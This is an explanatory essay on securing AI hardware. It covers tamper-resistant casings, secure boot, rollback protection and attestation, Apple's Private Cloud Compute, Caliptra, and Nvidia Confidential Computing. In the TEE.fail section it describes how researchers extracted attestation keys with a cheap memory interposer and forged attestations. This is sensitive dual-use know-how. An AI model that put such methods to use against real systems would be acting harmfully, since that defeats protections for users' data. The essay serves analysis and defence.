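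Nearly everything that makes a casing secure also makes it a good insulator. Epoxy and urethane trap heat, and a vent leaves an opening in the wall. Petrie and Aarne describe two places for the boundary. It can go between the chip and its cooler, where it must be extremely thin and conduct heat very well, or around both, where the air or liquid has to pass through it. They suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a tool, or a sealed liquid loop that transfers its heat at the wall. None of the certified products shows that either would work at 1,200 watts.

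The alarm thresholds would have to change too. Powerful GPUs commonly run at 70 °C or more under load, while the 4770 pauses at 83 °C and destroys its secrets at 90 °C. It also treats a rapid temperature change as an attack, but an accelerator heats up quickly whenever a large job starts. The thresholds could be raised, but an attacker could then heat the device more, or change its temperature faster, without setting off the alarm.

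### Repair and false alarms

A bank can replace a failed card for a small part of its budget and restore the keys from a backup. An AI company that could not open its accelerators' casings for repair would lose much more. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, the chance that a casing with *k* accelerators had at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is 5 percent for a single accelerator, 34 percent for a server with eight, and 97.5 percent for one of Nvidia's racks with 72.

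Small casings therefore look better for repair, but they take longer to design because each has to fit a particular accelerator closely. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators into large casings so that a few failures don't matter. If 5 percent of accelerators fail each year, a rack of 72 would lose about 13 in four years, so the owner would have to buy nearly a fifth more hardware than it needs. Spares also work better in some networks than in others. Nvidia's rack connects its accelerators through central switches, which can route around a dead one fairly easily, but Google arranges its TPU accelerators in a grid, where a single failure causes real routing problems.

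False alarms add to the losses. If a data center has 100,000 accelerators, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of destroying itself in a false alarm, the owner loses about 100 a year. At $35,000 each, this costs $3.5 million, only a thousandth of what all the accelerators cost. The owner may care more about the interruptions, since a training run across all of them would lose an accelerator about twice a week.

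These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but some would not be. If the cooling failed in a building full of accelerators that react as IBM's coprocessors do, thousands of them could destroy themselves within minutes. The 4770's lower temperature limit is about as cold as an aircraft hold can get, so every unit in a badly packed shipment could arrive no longer working. Military equipment makers face an even wider temperature range, from −55 °C to +155 °C.

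A low but steady rate of false alarms would also help a dishonest owner. An owner who loses 100 accelerators a year to false alarms could practise tampering on a few more and report those as false alarms too. An inspector would have to examine the dead accelerators to detect this, so tamper response doesn't remove the need for inspections.

Erasing the keys may also be the wrong reaction for an accelerator. A bank module is worth attacking for its keys, so erasing them makes it useless to a thief. But thieves want an accelerator for its computing power, and if it can run without its keys, erasing them protects the secrets and still leaves the thief with a working chip. The 4770 avoids this because it can't start without its secrets. An accelerator would need something similar, which is one of the problems the FlexHEG proposal tries to solve.

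### Secret designs

Petrie and Aarne report that neither IBM nor Private Machines has published much about the tamper resistance of its current products. They attribute this to a common practice in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography and makers try to slow them down by hiding the design. Secrecy makes some sense here because publishing a casing's design shows attackers where the sensors are, whereas a published encryption method can remain secure as long as its key is secret.

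This is acceptable for a bank, because the bank and IBM are on the same side, but it is more of a problem for a casing meant to enforce rules between rival governments. Each government would want to know that the other had no hidden way into the casing, and a certificate from a laboratory licensed by the US government is unlikely to satisfy China.

The 4758 suggests that a strong casing doesn't have to be so secret. Anderson points to an extensive literature on its history, hardware and software, and his group still failed to attack the hardware after five years of trying. Götte and Scheuermann went further and published their code and data, but their circuit has not yet been attacked for nearly as long. The 4758 also had to protect a bank's keys on a card that used little power, whereas an accelerator's owner could have thousands of units to experiment on.

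## Checking parts and firmware: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the Caliptra design

IBM's casing protects a small card. The server around it has thousands of parts and many separate pieces of firmware. Few servers have a sensing mesh around all of that, so anyone relying on the machine has to check it in other ways. Apple has described how it checks its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers along the whole route from factory to data center. These servers handle requests to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run.

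The server must read a request to answer it, so encrypting the request in transit is not enough. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, written for the service's launch in 2024, sets the goal that nobody except the user can access the data, not even Apple's staff. The attackers Apple considered include people who alter servers in the supply chain or get into its data centers. Apple designs and runs these servers, so the maker and the buyer are the same company. The user has reason to doubt the machine because they never see it.

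### Parts, seals and certificates

Apple starts checking its Private Cloud Compute servers during manufacture. It inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, Apple checks it again before letting it handle any requests. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process.

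In the dispute over Super Micro's motherboards, customers had no trusted picture of an unaltered board. Apple has one for every server, so an intruder who adds a component in transit has to get past both the tamper switch and the comparison with the image. The images help less against changes made before Apple took them. An extra part would then stand out only if Apple also compared the image with the design, and a chip with circuits altered at the foundry would probably look normal from the outside.

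Once a server has passed, Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys. These keys depend on a secret in the server's Secure Enclave, a small security processor inside Apple's chips. Other companies use "secure enclave" to mean a protected area of the main processor, which the next section covers. A user's device sends nothing to a server without a valid certificate.

The certificate ties the inspection result to a particular chip, so a replica without that chip's key could not use it. However, the certificate reflects the server's condition on the day of the check. Apple has to detect any later tampering through the tamper switch, the building's security or a further check.

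At first, users had to take Apple's word for most of this. Since 2025, Apple has published reports by an independent auditor on how it prepares the servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information inside. The first covered the year to July 2025, and Apple planned to publish a new one each quarter covering the preceding twelve months. The auditor gives "reasonable assurance" that Apple's controls worked, but no opinion on the AI services themselves. The reports are useful evidence that Apple follows its procedures, but weaker evidence that the procedures would stop a skilled intruder, because such an audit is different from trying to defeat the checks, as Johnston's team did with seals.

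### How secure boot works

An inspection of the parts says little about the firmware, which secure boot checks at every start.

Secure boot relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. SHA-384, a common choice, produces 384 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A maker therefore signs a firmware file by signing its hash.

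1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program from read-only memory. The maker fixed this program in the chip at the factory, and nobody can rewrite it.
2. The program loads the next piece of firmware from storage, computes its hash, and checks the signature with the maker's public key. The chip also contains a copy of this key, or a hash of it, that nobody can change.
3. If the signature is valid, the new firmware runs, and it checks the next piece in the same way, up to the operating system.
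4. If the signature is invalid, the device stops or loads a known good copy, and the unapproved code never runs.

Secure boot is thus a form of tamper resistance, and Apple extends it beyond the start-up code. All code that can run on a PCC server must be on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and the list cannot change while the server is running. Apple also left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use in an emergency, since an intruder could use them too.

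Like IBM's cards, PCC servers make a large amount of data unreadable by getting rid of a small key. The Secure Enclave creates a new random key for the server's storage at every restart and doesn't keep the old one. Data written before the restart then becomes unreadable, even if a software error left it behind.

Petrie and Aarne note that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attacks, because on devices without protection against abnormal voltage, an attacker can make the signature check pass when it should fail. FIPS 140-3 sets voltage requirements partly for this reason. Secure boot also depends on the maker keeping its signing key secret.

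### Old firmware with a valid signature

Suppose that version 5 of a device's firmware has a security flaw and version 6 fixes it. The maker signed both, so secure boot accepts both. An intruder who can replace the firmware can reinstall version 5 without forging anything.

Rollback protection prevents this. The device stores a minimum version number in protected memory and refuses to run older firmware, even with a valid signature. After the update, the maker raises the minimum to 6, and version 5 will no longer start. The stored number must never decrease, so designers often record it in fuses, tiny links in the chip that the device can blow but not restore.

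Rollback protection also prevents the owner from reinstalling older firmware. If version 6 crashes under a particular workload, a data center operator can't return to version 5 while waiting for a fix. Makers therefore have a reason to delay raising the minimum allowed version, and until they do, an intruder can still install the old firmware and exploit its flaw.

### How attestation works

Attestation gives remote users evidence of whether a server's secure boot worked. The device measures each piece of code by computing its hash, and the root of trust later signs a statement of the results.

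The order of events matters. Each stage of the start-up measures the next stage *before* running it. A Trusted Platform Module, for example, keeps the measurements in a running record *R*. When a new measurement *m* arrives, the module joins it to the old record and hashes the two together:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

*H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a value of its choice, because that would mean finding an input that produces a given hash. If someone replaces the third piece of firmware with a malicious one, the second piece adds the malicious firmware's hash to the record before that firmware starts, and the malicious firmware can't remove it. The record returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts, which also restarts the measuring.

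A verifier, for example a program on the user's phone, can then check the device:

1. The verifier sends a random number, as in the key check that would have exposed the Thai replicas, and the root of trust signs it together with the record.
2. The verifier checks the signature, and checks through a chain of certificates that the key belongs to a genuine device from the expected maker.
3. It compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce, and checks that the firmware is not below a minimum version.
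4. If everything matches, the verifier sends its data. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Step 3 is the easiest to neglect. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical introduction to AMD's confidential computing feature, stresses that attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not whether that code is correct. If someone has hidden a backdoor in the software, the attestation will still report its measurement accurately, so somebody has to examine the software and record its hash beforehand.

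It also matters who keeps the reference values, because a provider that can change them can make any software pass. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes one solution, used by sol pbc, a small company whose journal app can send work to an AI model on rented Microsoft servers. Before sending work, the app checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, as well as a fresh statement of what the machine booted and evidence from the Nvidia GPU. It refuses processor firmware below a minimum level, and if any check fails, it does not fall back to a less secure route. The reference values are inside the open-source app on the user's device, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. The IAEA similarly keeps the photographs of its seals at headquarters, away from the state it inspects.

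| | What it does | When it acts | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Blocks code without an approved signature | Before the code runs | Old, flawed or malicious code that the maker signed |
| Rollback protection | Blocks signed firmware below a minimum version | Before the code runs | Flaws in the current version |
| Attestation | Signs a record of the code that the device loaded | When a verifier asks | Flaws in code that matches the reference values |

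None of the three looks for extra hardware, which is why Apple also needs the images and the tamper switch.

### A public log of permitted software

Apple publishes its reference values, the measurements of all code that runs on PCC, in an append-only log, so anyone can detect if Apple removes or changes an entry. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log.

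The log protects users against Apple as well as against intruders. If Apple, perhaps under pressure from a government, wanted to run a special version of the software that copied requests, it would have to enter that version in the log first, and the entry would stay there for researchers to find. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner, so for up to three months outsiders might not be able to examine software that is already handling requests. Like a seal, the log doesn't prevent Apple from running bad software, but Apple could not hide afterwards that it had done so.

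Apple also released parts of the source code, the start-up firmware in unencrypted form, and tools that let researchers run the server software on a Mac. It offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, as SecurityWeek reported in 2024.

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, received $150,000 in 2026 for finding an error in a check that a server makes when it starts. According to Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, the error let him write files with the highest system privileges and divert data connected with AI requests to his own machine. The server was presumably running software that Apple had signed and logged, so attestation would have shown nothing wrong. Publishing the software still helped, because outsiders could study it and had a reason to report what they found.

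### Making one altered server less useful

In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 accelerators, one of them altered, inspectors who checked 300 had a 3 percent chance of finding it. Apple has the same difficulty. It assumes a sophisticated attacker might get past its checks on a few servers, and tries to limit what the attacker would gain.

A user's device encrypts each request for a small group of servers instead of the whole fleet. If there were 10,000 servers and each request were encrypted for a random group of 40 (Apple's real numbers may be quite different), one altered server could decrypt at most 0.4 percent of requests.

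That would still be worrying for a frequent user, because someone who sends 200 requests has about a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.996^200) that at least one is encrypted for the altered server. So Apple also tries to stop the attacker from knowing whose requests they are. The information outside the encrypted part of a request doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. To steer one person's requests to the altered server by internet address, an attacker would have to take over both the relay and the system that assigns requests to servers. If the attacker instead steered everybody's requests there, the pattern would show up in statistics that outsiders can audit.

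A spy who wants a particular person's data would therefore have to alter a large share of the servers, which is expensive and makes discovery much more likely. This works because PCC handles a huge number of small, unrelated requests. The same approach would not help a company that trains one valuable model on a few thousand accelerators, since any one of those accelerators may hold something worth stealing.

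### Moving into Google's data centers

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that it would also run PCC on Google's servers with Nvidia GPUs. Apple had previously run the service only on its own chips. It now depends on parts it did not design, in buildings it does not control.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures against supply chain attacks. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, so an attacker would have to get past the ledger to add a machine. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation also rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who extracted one vendor's key could forge only half of the evidence. The IAEA's rule of pairing two measures with no common way of failing has the same purpose. Asad and colleagues point out that ordinary confidential computing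 replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, the chipmaker, and a second root of trust reduces that concentration.

The servers combine Intel processors, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chip, which Google installs across its fleet as a root of trust. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple also wrote open-source software for the host machine so that outsiders can inspect the layer underneath the AI service. Apple must still approve all the software before its devices will trust it.

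The physical side of the extension to Google's servers has less public documentation than the original service. Apple's announcement does not mention any imaging of components or any outside observer for those servers. The four audit reports that Apple had listed by July 2026 could not cover them either, because the latest audit ended in April. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer and promised an updated security guide later in the year. Its own servers continue to run in parallel, and the companies have not disclosed how much capacity is moving or to which regions, according to InfoQ (2026).

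### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Apple could check its first PCC servers so closely because it had designed them. Most data center operators buy processors, accelerators, network cards and storage from many suppliers, and each part may have its own root of trust with a private design. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that any chipmaker can build into its chips. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes it as a reusable block for processors, GPUs and accelerators.

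The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group, manages Caliptra and publishes its specification, hardware design and firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can contribute, but the four founding companies make up the technical committee and settle major questions by a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, any three can overrule the fourth.

When a chip that contains Caliptra starts, it measures its code and configuration and sends the results to the Caliptra block, which stores them and signs reports with keys derived from a secret unique to that chip. Because the surrounding chip supplies the measurements, a report is only as reliable as the part of the chip that takes them. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written by a semiconductor research firm after the launch, described the original scope as limited to detection, so the design mainly provides tamper evidence.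 It also supports tamper resistance by authorizing firmware updates, which NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists among its main uses. Microsoft hired NCC Group, a security firm, to examine version 0.9 before the first full release.

The Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024) dates version 1.0 to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. Version 2.0 added a larger subsystem around the original block. The newest hardware release appears to be 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced in October 2025. The design provides for two kinds of manufacturer key, one of them meant to withstand future quantum computers. A chip may stay in use for years with its signature check fixed in read-only memory, so a maker that chose a weak method might be unable to replace it.

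Caliptra's founders include Nvidia and AMD, which sell most of the accelerators on the open market, and Google and Microsoft, which design accelerators for their own data centers. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to demand Caliptra from their suppliers of computing, networking and storage chips. In October 2025 Microsoft wrote of "broad adoption" in secure devices since version 1.0. But no accelerator maker seems to have published a list of the models that contain it, so a buyer would have to ask about each one. Interest has spread beyond the founders, however. Intel was missing from the developers in December 2024, according to Shah's *chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon*, but it was among the companies due to provide speakers when CHIPS Alliance announced sessions on Caliptra and a related project for October 2026.

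An open design would only partly help a buyer who distrusts the maker, like the Chinese regulator in the H20 affair. The regulator's engineers could check the design for a backdoor, but they would still have to confirm that the physical chip matched it, and Caliptra is one small block in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

### What Nvidia publishes

Nvidia gives outsiders enough information to use its root of trust, but much less to examine it. Its recent data center GPUs contain a private key from the factory, with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A GPU can sign a report on its firmware, and Nvidia publishes signed reference values and software for checking these reports. Other companies rely on this. The journal app that jer and extro describe checks the GPU's evidence against Nvidia's certificates, and Nvidia says Apple now uses its GPUs for PCC.

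The internal design of Nvidia's root of trust, however, does not seem to be public in the way that Caliptra's is, and the keys, certificates and reference values all come from Nvidia. A check against those values should reveal whether someone altered an accelerator's firmware between the factory and the customer, but, as in the H20 dispute, it can't rule out tampering by Nvidia itself. Apple's second, independent root of trust doesn't remove this problem, because a second vendor can attest to what a machine loaded but can't inspect the inside of Nvidia's chip.

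### Failures of the checks, and what makers could repair

On February 3, 2025, Google's security researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD's server processors checked the signatures on microcode, the lowest level of code in a processor. The check used an unsuitable hash function, so someone with administrator access to a machine could load microcode that AMD had never approved. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers made a processor's random number instruction return the number 4 every time. The flaw was most serious for confidential computing, which is supposed to protect data on a rented server from the server's administrator.

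AMD could fix this flaw in processors it had already sold. Google reported it in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix that December, before the flaw was made public. The fix included new firmware whose version appears in the attestation report, so a customer renting a server could check that the operator had installed it, rather than taking the operator's word. A verifier with a minimum firmware level, like the one in the journal app, can reject servers that fall below it.

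Another AMD failure is harder to undo. Asad and colleagues report that researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract a secret from the first generation of processors with this feature. Each processor derives its attestation keys from its secret, so anyone who has the secret can forge reports for that processor. AMD can fix the firmware but can't replace the secret, which it set in fuses at the factory.

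Nvidia's security researchers found a flaw in how the management controllers in Super Micro's servers checked new firmware, and Super Micro fixed it in January 2025. In September the security firm Binarly disclosed that attackers could get around the fix, and that a second flaw also let unapproved firmware past the check. An intruder who already had administrator access to a controller could install firmware that would survive a reinstall of the operating system.

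Super Micro released new firmware to repair these flaws after its first repair failed, but each owner had to install it. An update is less reassuring if an intruder has already taken over the controller, because the malicious firmware might report a successful update without making one. The owner would need to check the controller from outside, for example by reading its storage chip directly, or replace the chip.

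Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its graphics cards failed without any flaw in a signature. In February 2021, when miners were buying so many cards that gamers could hardly find one, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. Nvidia said the limit did not depend only on the driver, the software through which a computer uses the card, because a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented its removal. In March, Nvidia released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said the driver had accidentally included code for internal development, and withdrew it.

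The driver came from Nvidia, so it would have passed a signature check without anyone breaking anything, and withdrawing it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The AMD and Super Micro repairs worked because most owners wanted the flaw fixed, but miners had a reason to keep the driver, since installing a repair would halve a mining card's income.

From May 2021, Nvidia shipped new RTX 3060 cards with an updated mining limit that required a newer driver, so the leaked driver did not work with them. This was in effect rollback protection, but Nvidia could not apply it to cards it had already sold.

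## Secure enclaves: Nvidia's Confidential Computing

Attestation can show a remote customer which code a server has loaded, but it doesn't stop the server's operator from reading the customer's data while that code runs. The operator of an ordinary rented server controls the hypervisor, the program that divides the machine among customers, and can use it to read or change anything in a customer's memory.

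A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that the hypervisor can't access. Intel and AMD make server processors with enclaves big enough for a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The operator can still start, pause or stop the machine, but sees only encrypted data.

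Most AI work happens on the accelerator, so an enclave only in the CPU would leave the model and the users' requests exposed once they moved to the GPU. Nvidia therefore extended the protection to its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. The feature, called Confidential Computing, uses the H100's factory-installed key.

### What Nvidia encrypts

The GPU can't read the processor's protected memory directly, so the two chips exchange data through a staging area in ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, describes the exchange. The sender encrypts each message before placing it in the buffer and attaches a tag computed from the encrypted contents. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ, which catches any alteration.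 Both sides also count messages and mix the count into the encryption, so a recorded message fails if someone resends it.

Confidential mode also limits indirect access to the GPU. A server's management controller normally has wide access to the hardware, but in confidential mode it can read only basic health data from the GPU. The GPU also turns off its debugging port and performance counters, because the counters could help an outsider work out what a program is doing.

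The coverage has grown with each generation.

| Generation | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | Largest protected unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | A server with eight GPUs |
| Blackwell (B200) | Encrypted | Encrypted | A server with eight GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | A rack with 72 GPUs |

Hopper doesn't encrypt data crossing NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. A customer who rents a whole eight-GPU Hopper server gets all eight GPUs inside one enclave, so no other customer can listen in. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own high-bandwidth memory either, and Blackwell added encryption for both NVLink and the memory. The memory would be hard for an intruder to reach anyway, since it sits in the same package as the chip.

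Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. An Nvidia executive quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* called the result the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". Nvidia lists the rack as in full production. Nvidia makes the CPUs as well as the GPUs, so a customer who uses the rack no longer has to rely on Intel or AMD, but has to rely on Nvidia for both.

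### One answer about two chips

A remote user wants to verify that the processor's enclave and the GPU are genuine and that the two are working together. On Intel servers, this works roughly as follows.

1. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts.
2. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU's firmware. From then on they encrypt their traffic.
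3. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with its own key. A verifier can confirm from this that Nvidia made the GPU and that it is in confidential mode, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, and can compare the firmware with reference values from Nvidia.
4. Software in the virtual machine adds the GPU's evidence to its own measurements, and the processor's attestation key signs the whole. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system of this kind on an Intel processor and an H100.
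5. The user checks both sets of evidence and sends data only if everything matches.

Like the key check discussed for the Thai warehouse, the GPU's report doesn't show where the GPU is. Only the software in the enclave connects the GPU to this machine, and the user trusts that software because the processor has signed a measurement of it. The joint attestation is therefore only as secure as the processor's key, even though the valuable work happens on the GPU.

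Outsiders have had some difficulty checking the GPU's half. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to reconstruct much of the system because Nvidia keeps most of the relevant components closed and leaves many technical details undefined, though it has opened some components, such as its kernel drivers. The researchers reported their security findings to Nvidia.

### The slowdown on Blackwell

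Operators will not use Confidential Computing if it makes their accelerators much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel Xeon 6 processor. With well-configured software, running a trained model was about 1 to 3 percent slower with the protection on. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 percent slower on four GPUs and 3 percent slower on eight. On a single GPU with adjusted software, the slowdown was under 1 percent.

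Standard software did much worse, losing 30 to 40 percent. One reason is that the processor encrypts every instruction it sends to the GPU, which adds at least 12 microseconds each time. A test program that sent about 181 instructions for each piece of output took 2.6 milliseconds per step without the protection and 6.4 with it. When the program bundled all the instructions into one, the protection added only 4 percent.

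Training performance fell by 10 to 13 percent, and bundling doesn't help there. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, and Blackwell has to encrypt all of it. If the same loss held for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, turning on the protection would mean losing the performance of 1,000 or more of them. The loss could well be different at that scale, because Asad and Grunseid tested one server and didn't measure traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on.

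Both of them work at Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have some interest in reporting a low figure. But they describe their set-up in detail, publish their unfavorable results too, and cite a similar result from Nvidia. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026) found a clear delay for users on the older H100 and advised operators to measure each model instead of assuming a single overhead. For serving models on Blackwell, speed no longer seems to be a good reason to leave the protection off.

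### One company in two roles

Asad and colleagues describe AMD's threat model, which treats the software that the cloud operator runs underneath the customer's virtual machine as hostile, but trusts whoever hosts the running machine not to attack it physically. In most clouds the same company does both, so the customer distrusts the company's software but still relies on the company not to attack the hardware.

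| What the operator might do | Does the protection cover it? |
|---|---|
| Read or alter a customer's data with its own software | Yes |
| Take the memory out of a machine that is switched off | Yes |
| Record the traffic between processor and GPU | Yes |
| Attach equipment to the processor or memory of a running machine | No |
| Shut the machine down or refuse to run the customer's work | No |

Intel sets much the same limits on protection. The enclave also can't protect a customer from flaws in the customer's own code, and its security depends on the chipmaker being honest. Chantasantitam and colleagues followed the same convention for their own system, which also doesn't cover physically swapped GPUs.

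### TEE.fail

In 2025, three pieces of research showed how little money it takes to attack a secure enclave with physical access to the machine. The last and most serious was *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), named after "trusted execution environment", the technical term for an enclave. *TEE.fail* obtained attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. The attack used equipment costing less than $1,000, some of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

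With a stolen key, the researchers could sign a statement that any computer was a genuine Intel enclave. They then ran AI work on a GPU with no enclave protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They didn't need to steal a key from a GPU, because they could present a report from a genuine GPU in a different computer as their own. A customer checking the evidence would have seen nothing wrong, while the operator could have read every request.

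The researchers also extracted secret keys from a program running in an enclave on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, but they did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The AMD attack is therefore more limited, because it exposes the data in one enclave but does not let the attacker pass off other machines as protected.

The same group had published an earlier version, WireTap, and other researchers had published Battering RAM. Both attacks needed a device attached to the machine and worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that TEE.fail works on newer DDR5 memory, and so affects the processors on which Nvidia's Confidential Computing depends. The affected Intel families include Xeon 6, which Asad and Grunseid used in their test server.

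The $1,000 figure presumably excludes the server, and it doesn't account for the skill of a team that had already done this once. Like the times in the Los Alamos seal tests, it reflects what practised people can do. The team thinks hobbyists could do it too, but hasn't demonstrated this. Nobody appears to have reported a real theft of this kind, though a successful one would leave little evidence.

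Chuang and colleagues also tested their results on live services. In BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, they showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without being noticed. In the Secret Network, a system for confidential contracts, all participating machines shared one master key, so compromising a single machine was enough to expose the whole network.

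Each Intel processor has its own key, but a user who accepts any genuine Intel processor will also accept a forgery signed with any one stolen key. An attacker therefore needs to break into only one machine of their choice, such as a server bought for the purpose. Chipmakers can withdraw their approval of a processor with a stolen key, but only after they learn of the theft.

### What the makers answered

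Intel and AMD published replies on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD does not plan to provide mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that it could not repair existing processors with an update, because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt the memory.

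The researchers informed Nvidia in June 2025, and it acknowledged the finding and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Nvidia doesn't seem to have issued an advisory like Intel's or AMD's. Its August 2025 white paper, published after the researchers' report but before the public disclosure, puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside Confidential Computing's protection.

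Chip makers sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. Researchers reported another vulnerability in AMD's processors that required physical access, and in December 2025 AMD released fixes for several generations while maintaining that the vulnerability was outside its threat model (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a memory check at start-up, and the attestation report now shows whether the check has run. AMD seems to fix physical weaknesses when it can do so in firmware, but declines when the fix would require a new chip.

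### A fair limit, or a gap that buyers were not told about

Asad and colleagues think TEE.fail and the related attacks confirm that AMD was right to leave physical attacks out of its threat model, since defending against them takes different and much more expensive measures. The makers had also published this limit beforehand. Enclaves still remove a great deal of risk, because without one a single dishonest administrator could copy the data of thousands of customers from a desk. Getting past the enclave requires taking equipment to a particular machine in a building with guards and cameras, and a cloud provider caught doing this would lose far more than it could gain.

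Chuang and colleagues object that many services use enclaves so that their users don't have to trust the operator, who is the attacker that the threat model excludes. For example, some cryptocurrency networks let any machine join if it presents a valid attestation, regardless of where it is or who owns it.

The makers' own descriptions are also less clear than their defenders suggest. Nvidia's white paper lists "protection against basic physical attacks" as a goal, which it explains as ensuring that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data". An interposer is a device placed between two components to observe what passes between them. TEE.fail used an interposer on DDR memory, so by Nvidia's own wording the protection should have withstood this attack. But Nvidia leaves the protection of that memory to the processor makers, Intel and AMD, which exclude interposers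 from the attacks they promise to protect against. A buyer would have to read both Nvidia's and the processor maker's documents to discover this gap.

Even specialists describe the protection inconsistently. In their benchmark, Asad and Grunseid include "someone with physical access" among those who could read data on an ordinary server, and write that confidential computing "closes this gap". In the AMD primer, dated the same month, Asad and two other colleagues explain that the physical host has to be trusted. The benchmark's claim is probably loose wording, since Asad and Grunseid tested only speed and took the security as given, but a buyer could easily take it literally.

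The limit seems fair for a hospital that rents servers directly from a large cloud company, because the hospital knows whose data center it is using and can judge the risk. The gap is real for the hospital's patients, or for the users of an app that runs on rented servers. They see at most a valid attestation, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) found that existing attestations certify what code is running but not where.

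### A key without sensors around it

Attestation is evidence only while the signing key stays secret. According to *πCreds* (2026), extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". Unlike altering the firmware, stealing the key does not change the measurements.

A valid signature from IBM's 4770 card also shows that its sensors have detected no intrusion. Intel and AMD servers have no comparable sensors around the processor and its memory. The signing key remains in place after an intrusion, so a server continues to pass every check even if the intruder has copied the key.

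The makers could probably have offered more protection by giving up some speed or memory capacity. The memory encryption in Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers protected better against this kind of attack, but it could handle only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption so that the server version could handle a terabyte. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the general trend has been toward enclaves with very little slowdown, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attacks. The 1 to 3 percent slowdown on Blackwell therefore leaves out the cost of the guarded building that its protection assumes.

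### Proving whose building it is

Properly fixing the weakness would require redesigning the processor's memory encryption. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (September 2026) judged that waiting for this was unrealistic. Most responses so far are instead attempts to prove that a machine is somewhere nobody would attack it.

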